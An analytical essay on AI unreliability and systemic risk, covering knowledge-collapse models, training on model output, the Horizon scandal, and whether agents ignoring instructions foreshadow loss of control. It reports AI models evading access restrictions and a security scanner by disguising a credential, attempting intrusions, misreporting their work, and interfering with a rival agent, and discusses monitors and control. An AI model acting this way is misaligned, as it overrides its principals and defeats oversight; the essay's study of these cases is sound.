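The number comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain general knowledge when little of it is left. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter, while the reward for learning falls by about 29%. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is below that, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

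| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Settles above zero, but lower for more accurate AI |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Survives if it starts above a tipping point, otherwise disappears |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Disappears whatever the starting level |

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal of the model, points out that nobody has measured this elasticity. It probably varies a great deal between fields. Doctors must complete years of training whatever AI can do, while amateur programmers can stop learning whenever they like. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the working paper, accepts that AI would erode but not eliminate knowledge in professions that require such training.

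This result complicates the worry about unreliability, because the collapse comes from very accurate AI. People who know that AI's advice is poor have a reason to keep learning. The model implies that regulators could preserve knowledge by suspending AI agents until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently capping the accuracy of their advice.

But the model also assumes that people know how accurate the AI is. If they trusted it too much, they would stop learning, as they would if its advice were excellent, and then make bad decisions because it wasn't. Acemoglu and colleagues don't analyse this case, but it follows from their reasoning if people's effort to learn depends on how accurate they think the AI is. It is also the best explanation of how unreliability could lead to knowledge collapse, since overconfident answers encourage too much trust.

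Critics dispute other assumptions. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, and argues that overlapping generations would change its conclusions about stability. This seems broadly right, since older people can teach a subject even when the young have little incentive to study it alone. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension. If AI adds even a little general knowledge each period, the community's stock can still fall very low but never reaches zero.

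The evidence so far is a decline in public sharing. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite similar changes on Wikipedia. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT leaves no public record for others. However, fewer posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge, since many of the missing questions may already have been answered on the site.

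### Models trained on model output

Errors could also build up from one generation of models to the next, because developers train models on text from the internet and models now generate some of that text. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the text became nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

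Chance alone can remove rare facts from training data. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 documents. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

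Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't normally discard their old data. They found that errors stopped growing when they kept the original human text and added each generation's output to it. Shumailov and colleagues had seen only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data.

Later findings are mixed. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved for a simplified type of model that even one artificial example in 1,000 can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser's result, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues found that mixing real web text with versions rephrased by a model made training faster, but textbook-style material written by a model could harm performance. In mathematics and games, where a program can check each answer,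 models can learn a lot from their own output.

AI models therefore seem unlikely to degenerate into nonsense, as long as developers keep their human text. But old text contains nothing about new diseases or new laws, so developers also need people to keep writing. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model to study a related problem, in which AI pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves what people learn. They also find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning in at least one respect.

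### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon, an accounting system used by Britain's Post Office, is a real case of software errors that institutions failed to correct for years. It was conventional software from Fujitsu, not a language model. After the Post Office introduced it in 1999, its faults made money appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

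Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, others lost their savings, and some killed themselves. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that more than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015.

The errors lasted because people with authority trusted the computer over the subpostmasters. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants had little access to such evidence. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that the Post Office's leaders should have realised Horizon had faults, yet they "maintained the fiction" that its figures could be trusted (Josh Payne, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, 2025). Convictions also helped protect Horizon. After a jury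 convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from blaming the system.

Horizon had been in use for two decades when the High Court ruled, in December 2019, that it had been unreliable, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The correction is still incomplete. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote in July 2026 that he was still "some months away" from finishing his report (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Police hope to have their files ready for charging decisions by late 2027 or early 2028.

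Horizon fits the first three of Kasirzadeh's stages well. Small faults entered the accounts, spread through contracts and courts, and led to convictions that made later defendants harder to believe. The case is good evidence that false records can do serious harm for 20 years in a country with a free press and independent courts. But there was no abrupt transition. The damage, though terrible for the victims, stayed within one institution, and campaigners, journalists and judges eventually exposed it.

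A language model's fabrications could be harder to expose than Horizon's errors, because a chatbot may give every user a different wrong answer and its victims might never notice a pattern. Subpostmasters in different towns had similar shortfalls, which helped them realise that the system was at fault once they found each other. But most people can check a chatbot's answer elsewhere, while subpostmasters had to use Horizon and couldn't see how it worked.

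### Whether the damage would build up and last

Societies usually repair damage between shocks, which Kasirzadeh's theory allows for. For example, judges now punish lawyers for citing invented cases, and Replit separated its databases after its agent deleted one. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* adds that people have long raised similar alarms about new technologies' effects on human thought. The best reply is that repair depends on people who can recognise an error without help from the system that made it. If overtrust leaves fewer such people, past recoveries are a poor guide to future ones. There is little evidence yet that overtrust is having this effect on a large scale.

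Another weak point is that Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the critical threshold lies or what unit to measure it in. She leaves this to later research, which would use historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. This is partly reasonable, since scientists often have good reason to think that an ecosystem has a tipping point before they can locate it. But an unspecified threshold also makes the theory hard to refute. Its supporters can treat a new scandal as evidence that damage is accumulating, and still say that damage is accumulating unnoticed if a decade passes without one.

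Kasirzadeh discusses a similar objection, that the theory is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should build simulations and look for warning signs. Simulations and warning signs can test the theory only if someone says in advance which results would count against it. An ecosystem close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers could similarly track how long courts, hospitals and scientific journals take to correct errors of a given kind. If those times stayed the same or fell while AI use grew, the accumulative argument would become less plausible.

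Even a severe decline might not be permanent. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse could reach everyone, but not why nobody could recover from it. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, and connections between countries helped distribute vaccines.

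The knowledge-collapse model gives a better reason to expect permanent harm. If the elasticity is above 4 and general knowledge falls far enough, it keeps disappearing even after a government bans AI agents, because people no longer know enough to make learning worthwhile. But this elasticity has not been measured, and real societies have libraries, schools and teachers that could help restart learning.

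Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, accumulative catastrophic risk, which doesn't require the collapse to be permanent. This version is easier to defend but still involves enormous harm. Ten million deaths would be enough for a global catastrophe on Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, and AI errors would have to kill 500,000 people a year to cause that many in 20 years. That is less than 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year, so people might not notice it quickly if the deaths had many different immediate causes. The recorded cases don't suggest a toll anywhere near that high.

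## The view that ignored instructions are an early form of loss of control

Yue managed to stop an agent that was deleting her email, but she had to run to her computer to do it. Some people worry more about what such incidents imply for later systems than about the email. They argue that if developers can't make an agent follow a plain instruction now, the same weakness will matter far more once agents are more capable and have more access.

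Marcus made a version of this argument in his 2023 essay, where he wrote that "the real issue is control" and urged people to treat language models as a "dress rehearsal" for later technology that might be even harder to control. He did not expect language models themselves to lead to superintelligence, so his comparison requires only that people keep connecting software they can't fully control to important services, whether or not later systems work like today's.

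### The argument from continuity

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers can't reliably make current agents stay within their instructions.
2. They will build more capable agents by similar methods, so those agents will sometimes overstep too.
3. More capable agents can get past more obstacles, and people will give them more access.
4. Oversteps will therefore do more harm, until one of them leaves people unable to regain control.

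Tests such as AuthorizationBench support the claim about current agents. The prediction about later agents is less certain, because models might become more obedient as they become more capable. The largest step in the argument is from harm to loss of control, which probably requires an agent that resists correction. An agent that wipes a company's data has done serious harm, but its owner can still switch it off.

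### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model attempted a public benchmark in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's rules tell participants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spending an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access before posting publicly.

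The instruction "only to Slack" was clear, and a technical barrier backed it up, so conflicting instructions seem a weak explanation, even though the model did obey one of the two texts. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on the public post. Their apparent obedience was partly a lack of persistence and skill, which is good evidence for the third step of the argument. A developer who had tested only those models could easily have concluded that they respected the limit.

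OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The leak was harmless because it concerned a training technique, but it was as irreversible as a leak of medical records would have been.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised a credential so the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. So the overstep was deliberate in the ordinary sense, but the model didn't hide it.

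OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, and trained the new model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. When the company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

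That judgement deserves some caution. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model tried, without a good reason, to get into other employees' machines, but failed. A failed attempt is minor if severity depends on the outcome, but the attempt matters more for the continuity argument, because a more capable model might have succeeded.

Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in July that agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about its agents' intrusion until a week after it happened. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It also held back a larger training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping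 the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized scope without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the Wall Street Journal did not say which. Without the tests or the scores,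 outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and having it persist through difficulties.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles, of which 80 are ordinary difficulties and 20 are limits it should respect. If it pushes through half of each kind, it overcomes 40 difficulties and breaks 10 limits. If it is trained to push through 90% of each, it overcomes 72 difficulties and breaks 18 limits. An agent that could tell a difficulty from a limit could overcome the same 72 difficulties without breaking any limits. The trade-off therefore exists only to the extent that models confuse the two,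 and better training might reduce it.

Obedience doesn't necessarily fall with each new model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, stayed within its authorized scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was assessing a product it was about to sell, but it also publicised the later decline. If both findings are right, obedience improved with one model and got worse with the next, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be more obedient.

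The decision also shows that OpenAI still had control. It tested the model, disliked the results and did not release it to the public. Someone who regards these failures as ordinary engineering problems can fairly cite the decision as an example of the process working.

### Whether the failures are random or directed

How worrying these failures are depends on their cause. If agents overstep at random, their failures resemble the accidents that Perrow studied, and backups and independent checks should catch many of them. An agent that consistently pursued an aim its developers didn't intend would be more dangerous, because it might look for ways around the checks.

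Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference. Most of the research took place in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from one run to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

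incoherence = variance / error.

For a simple case, give each run 1 point if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right in 60% of runs has an average of 0.6, so

- bias² = (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16
- variance = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- incoherence = 0.24 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.6.

A model that is always wrong in the same way has no variance at all, so its incoherence is 0.

| Runs in which the model is right | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
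|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always with the same mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

On a single right-or-wrong task, incoherence is the share of runs in which the model is right, so a high figure can mean that the model hardly ever fails. Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error formula for programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a related formula based on probabilities, and they report that different formulas gave similar results.

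They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its aims. For most tasks they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

Their clearest finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this, and the researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The errors in the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although the two groups were right about equally often.

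The results on model size were mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were equally incoherent or more so, but that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

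Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong aim. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Besides their measurements, they offer two reasons for this conclusion. First, a language model produces one step after another and doesn't naturally optimise anything, so developers have to train it to pursue a goal, which is hard. Second, small deviations add up over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

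The study leaves room for the opposite outcome. Part of a model's bias can come from a training objective that differs from what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues think their tasks were largely free of this problem. Where it exists, they worry that it would become the main source of error, because greater capability reduces the other kinds of error but makes the model better at achieving the wrong objective. Ignored instructions may well be such a case. If training mostly rewards finished tasks, a better-trained agent could overstep its instructions more consistently.

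### Criticism of the study

The blogger RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the usual sense. It would rate a superintelligent system that made only very small errors as highly incoherent if most of those errors were random, even though the system could still be dangerous to anyone it worked against. It would also rate a rock as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that acting unpredictably is the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, and so can be a sign of skill.

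RobertM also thinks the evidence on model size mostly points the other way. In Gemma 3, another family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. He objects that the small models that imitated an optimiser failed because they lacked ability, so their bias is no evidence either way about unwanted aims. A scheming model could also look friendly and incoherent in any of these tests by behaving well while researchers measured it.

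Hägele and colleagues claim that training rarely produces a steady optimiser, noting that such systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible ones. RobertM quotes a rebuttal he got from the model Claude Opus 4.5 that systems able to write grammatical English are equally rare. Training produces those anyway because developers aim for them, and developers are now aiming for agents that can pursue long tasks.

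In a reply, the research team agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between runs. The team promised a revision and used the term "error incoherence" in later versions of the paper and its summary. In the abstract, the team still predicts industrial accidents and considers consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal less likely.

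David Johnston partly defended the study in the same discussion. He argued that if models' abilities develop faster than their grasp of what people want, a capable model should fail consistently, because it would competently pursue the wrong thing. Largely random failures are some evidence against that hypothesis. He called the evidence "extremely weak", which seems right because the models are old and the tasks are far from the scenario in question.

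*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation between longer reasoning and incoherence but disputes its cause. For many questions, a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more in their answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

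None of these experiments measured whether an agent stayed within its authorization. The programming tasks tested whether the repair worked, and the safety questions tested what models say about themselves. AuthorizationBench did measure oversteps, but it ran each task only once in each configuration, so it can't separate random oversteps from consistent ones.

### Consistent oversteps

A later experiment comes closer. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two copies of the same model prepare separate software releases side by side on a shared system. Each copy's written assignment covered only its own release. Each copy could technically cancel or restart the other's work, but it could finish on time without doing so.

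The behaviour depended heavily on how Kanchi presented the choice. When the list of possible actions did not include interfering with the other copy, none of the three models in this part of the study interfered, though the tool remained available. Kanchi then listed the action, described its payoff and made each copy's score depend on outdoing the other. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 of its runs, while two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in all 100 of theirs.

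Those 52 runs don't look like random error. Kanchi had turned off most of the randomness in the model's output, so the runs show that it behaved consistently across versions of the task, but not whether it would do so in repeated attempts at one version. The conditions were also artificial, since few employers would reward one assistant for another's failure. Still, an ordinary scoring rule and a list of options were enough to make the model overstep consistently, without any instruction to misbehave.

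The newer models' restraint weakens the continuity argument, because it suggests that developers can train this behaviour away. But the models that refused mostly cited harm to the other copy, not the limits of their assignment, so they might still overstep where they saw no victim. In a related setting, Kanchi found that outside checks blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's work. But the checks could not stop an agent from exaggerating the urgency of its own work to get ahead, because doing so was within its authority.

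A model that behaves inconsistently between runs can still pursue one goal within a run, a distinction that the Hot Mess team's reply acknowledged. OpenAI notes that its model did not always attempt the same misaligned action when engineers replayed a situation. Yet in the run that ended on GitHub, it worked towards a single result for an hour. If a capable agent worked persistently against its instructions in 1% of sessions, and nobody could predict which, the study's measure would class its errors as almost entirely random. At 1,000 sessions a day, there would still be ten such sessions daily.

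This weakens the argument that blundering systems can't take over, but it doesn't show that they are trying to. In most of the cases OpenAI describes, the model was pursuing its assigned task. A loss of control would be more likely if a model also tried to keep its access or avoid being switched off. The published accounts of these cases don't describe a model doing either.

The view that ignored instructions are an early form of loss of control does not fit deceptively aligned models well. Such a model behaves well only until it can pursue its own goals, so it would have good reason to follow small instructions perfectly. Incidents like deleted databases would therefore tell us little about it, and a clean record would be weak evidence that a model is safe. The view is stronger for agents that openly overstep their instructions while pursuing their tasks.

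### Whether preventing small failures makes later ones worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that preventing early failures could be a mistake, even if those failures are warnings. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

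Their argument about AI has the same form:

1. AI will at some point have a serious safety failure.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't introduce the safety measures. If the damage AI could do doubled every year, for example, a measure that postponed the first failure by ten years would make that failure about 1,000 times worse. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a philosophical puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, but they find the argument surprisingly hard to refute.

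This applies only partly to unreliability, because "failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. No incident at Replit, PocketOS or OpenAI comes close. Those incidents are more like slips from which the climber recovers. Preventing slips could still lead her to climb higher, much as the practice inbox made Yue overconfident.

One reply is that safety might improve faster than danger grows, so that disaster never happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They also think near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. These are reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't establish that a disaster is certain, and the argument is much weaker if careful work could avoid one altogether.

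Another reply is that people learn from failures. In the version that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, people learn more from a more serious first failure, as a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Applied to AI, this would mean accepting a disaster with thousands of deaths for the sake of the lesson. A milder version is that people learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. For example, the public post by OpenAI's long-running model did little harm, and the company used the incident to develop new tests and a better monitor. OpenAI reports that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

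Cappelen and colleagues answer the appeal to learning by repeating their reasoning. They say that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This assumes that an earlier fall doesn't make the next one much less likely, which is the point in dispute. Their better answer is that people may apply lessons too slowly to keep up with AI's growing abilities. OpenAI's experience gives some support to both sides. Two months after describing how it had trained one model to stay within its limits, it shelved another that was worse at this than its predecessor. But its tests caught the problem before release.

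The argument also makes too little distinction between safety measures. Training an agent to be more obedient is like giving a climber chalk, because it encourages people to trust the agent with more. Narrow permissions are closer to a limit on how high the climber may go. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures that reduce damage, provided the measures don't speed up the development of more powerful AI. They also concede that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she does fall. Backups and a monitor that can pause a session seem to be like these handles.

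People can learn only from the failures they discover. OpenAI warns that a long-running model can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around it. If a model also misreports what it has done, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did in testing, developers may miss the failures they could learn the most from.

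## Whether reliability keeps pace with reliance, and whether errors occur together

People who regard unreliability as an ordinary harm expect the total damage to stay manageable, the errors to be scattered, and someone to catch most of them. The more alarming views require at least one of these expectations to be wrong. All three are questions of fact, and researchers have measured parts of each, but seldom the part that would settle which view is right.

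### Whether total harm rises or falls

Harm can grow while models improve, because people also use them more. A simple formula separates the causes:

expected harm = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × damage per uncaught error

Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and gets 6% of them wrong. People miss 10% of the errors, and each missed error costs $20. The expected harm is then 1,000,000 × 0.06 × 0.10 × $20 = $120,000 a day. The table shows how the expected harm changes if a new version cuts the error rate to 2% and other factors change too. All the figures are hypothetical.

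| Situation | Tasks a day | Error rate | Errors missed | Damage per missed error | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 million | 6% | 10% | $20 | $120,000 |
| New model, same use | 1 million | 2% | 10% | $20 | $40,000 |
| New model, five times the use | 5 million | 2% | 10% | $20 | $200,000 |
| Also, people check less | 5 million | 2% | 20% | $20 | $400,000 |
| Also, agents have more access | 5 million | 2% | 20% | $40 | $800,000 |

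In the last row, total harm is nearly seven times what it was with the old model, but harm per task has risen only from 12 to 16 cents. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary product might find that harm per task acceptable, while someone who worries about accumulating damage would ask whether society can repair the total.

The damage in the formula has to be an average over missed errors, because the average over all errors can be badly misleading. Suppose nine errors in ten cost $10 each and people miss 5% of them, while one in ten costs $1,000 and people miss half of those. The average error costs $109 and people miss 9.5% of all errors, so multiplying these averages gives about $10 of harm per error. The true figure is about $50, because expensive errors make up more than half of the missed errors.

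### Current fabrication rates

The most useful independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark consists of difficult factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to fabricate an answer than to give a correct one, and the best net score was 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By early September 2026, the best score Artificial Analysis listed was 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

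Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November, a large improvement in a year.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17% in April 2026, for Grok 4.20, and 4% in November, for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. This rate and its net score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or gave partial answers to the rest.

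A model can get a very low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues explain why limited ability can help keep the rate low. A model with no Māori can simply decline questions in Māori, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. The net score is therefore better evidence of progress than the hallucination rate.

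Fabrication is falling in most of the developers' own tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's internal set of prompts designed to induce errors. When told to reason only briefly, the company's GPT-5.6 Terra made errors on 53.6% of the prompts and its successor on 16.7%. With the most reasoning, the rates were about 22% and 4.3%.

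Progress isn't uniform, however. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic found that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. The card also describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compared four older models with newer ones from the same families and found that all four newer models were more honest about the limits of their knowledge. Four pairs are little evidence of a trend, because all four would improve one time in 16 even if new versions were as likely to get worse as better. The standard test doubles that probability to allow for results in either direction, which gives p = 0.125. That is the lowest value four pairs can give, so no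 result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

Invented references may be disappearing fastest. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that reran tests for 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three quirks had become stronger, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

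Falsehoods attached to real sources are harder to eliminate. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, asks models questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Even the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, fabricated something in about 30% of cases, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On the research questions, web search cut its rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%. The rate at which cited sources failed to support its claims fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. This matters for the formula because people are more likely to miss a misdescribed source than an invented one, as with court citations.

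None of these percentages can go into the formula as the error rate for everyday use. Researchers choose hard questions to tell good models apart, and most users ask easier ones. The best system HalluHard tested has also since had several successors. The figures show that error rates are clearly falling for the best models, but not how many false statements people receive in a day.

### Reliability over long tasks

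An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot's user reads each answer before asking for the next. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put this at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

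The same model's 80% horizon was about 3 hours. Few people would trust a model with payroll at an 80% chance of success, and a hospital would want far better odds. METR fits a curve to its results, and a curve through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80% would reach 99% at about four minutes. This extrapolation is rough, partly because a few badly designed tasks could account for most of the failures at that level. But it shows that a model can sometimes complete long tasks and still be dependable only on very short ones.

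Small risks of error at each step compound over a long job, as in the 1,000-step takeover plan. At 99% reliability per step, 100 independent steps all go right only about 37% of the time. Suppose developers then cut the failure rate per step to a tenth, and users respond by giving the agent jobs ten times as long. The chance of a faultless job is still about 37%.

An agent that corrected nine in ten of its errors in the original 100-step job would finish it without a lasting error about 90% of the time. Many failures are also harmless. For example, a program that won't run is obviously broken, and the user can throw it away. METR's horizons measure how often agents succeed, but not how much damage the agents do when they fail.

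### Growth in use and access

Falling prices and wider access push harm up. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much per unit of text as its predecessor and can operate desktop software for the user. OpenAI suggests using it to read incoming invoices and enter the details into accounting software, where a wrong figure could lead directly to a wrong payment. OpenAI also says Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of a task and to report what it could not do, so errors are probably becoming less frequent but more damaging.

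People are also delegating more of their work. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that the share of interactions in which users handed Claude Code a whole task rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. Ignored instructions made up a falling share of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, but the number of such failures may not have fallen.

The error rate per question is falling, use and access are growing, and nobody has published good figures for the share of errors that people miss or the damage that follows. Total harm could therefore be rising or falling. An annual audit could settle the question. Independent experts would take a random sample of real tasks, look for errors the users had missed, and estimate the resulting harm. If total harm fell for several years while use grew, the argument that harm is accumulating dangerously would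 lose its premise. If total harm rose faster than the resources people devote to correcting errors, the claim that society will absorb it would look doubtful.

AI companies would have to share private records for such an audit, with safeguards for their users. A sample of 10,000 tasks could measure the everyday harm from unreliability, but it would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in a million tasks. It would also provide little information about rare days when many things go wrong together.

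### How correlation changes the worst day

Suppose AI systems make N decisions a day, each with probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is Np, whether or not the errors are connected. The variation from day to day depends on ρ, the correlation between any two decisions. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the number of errors is

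Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

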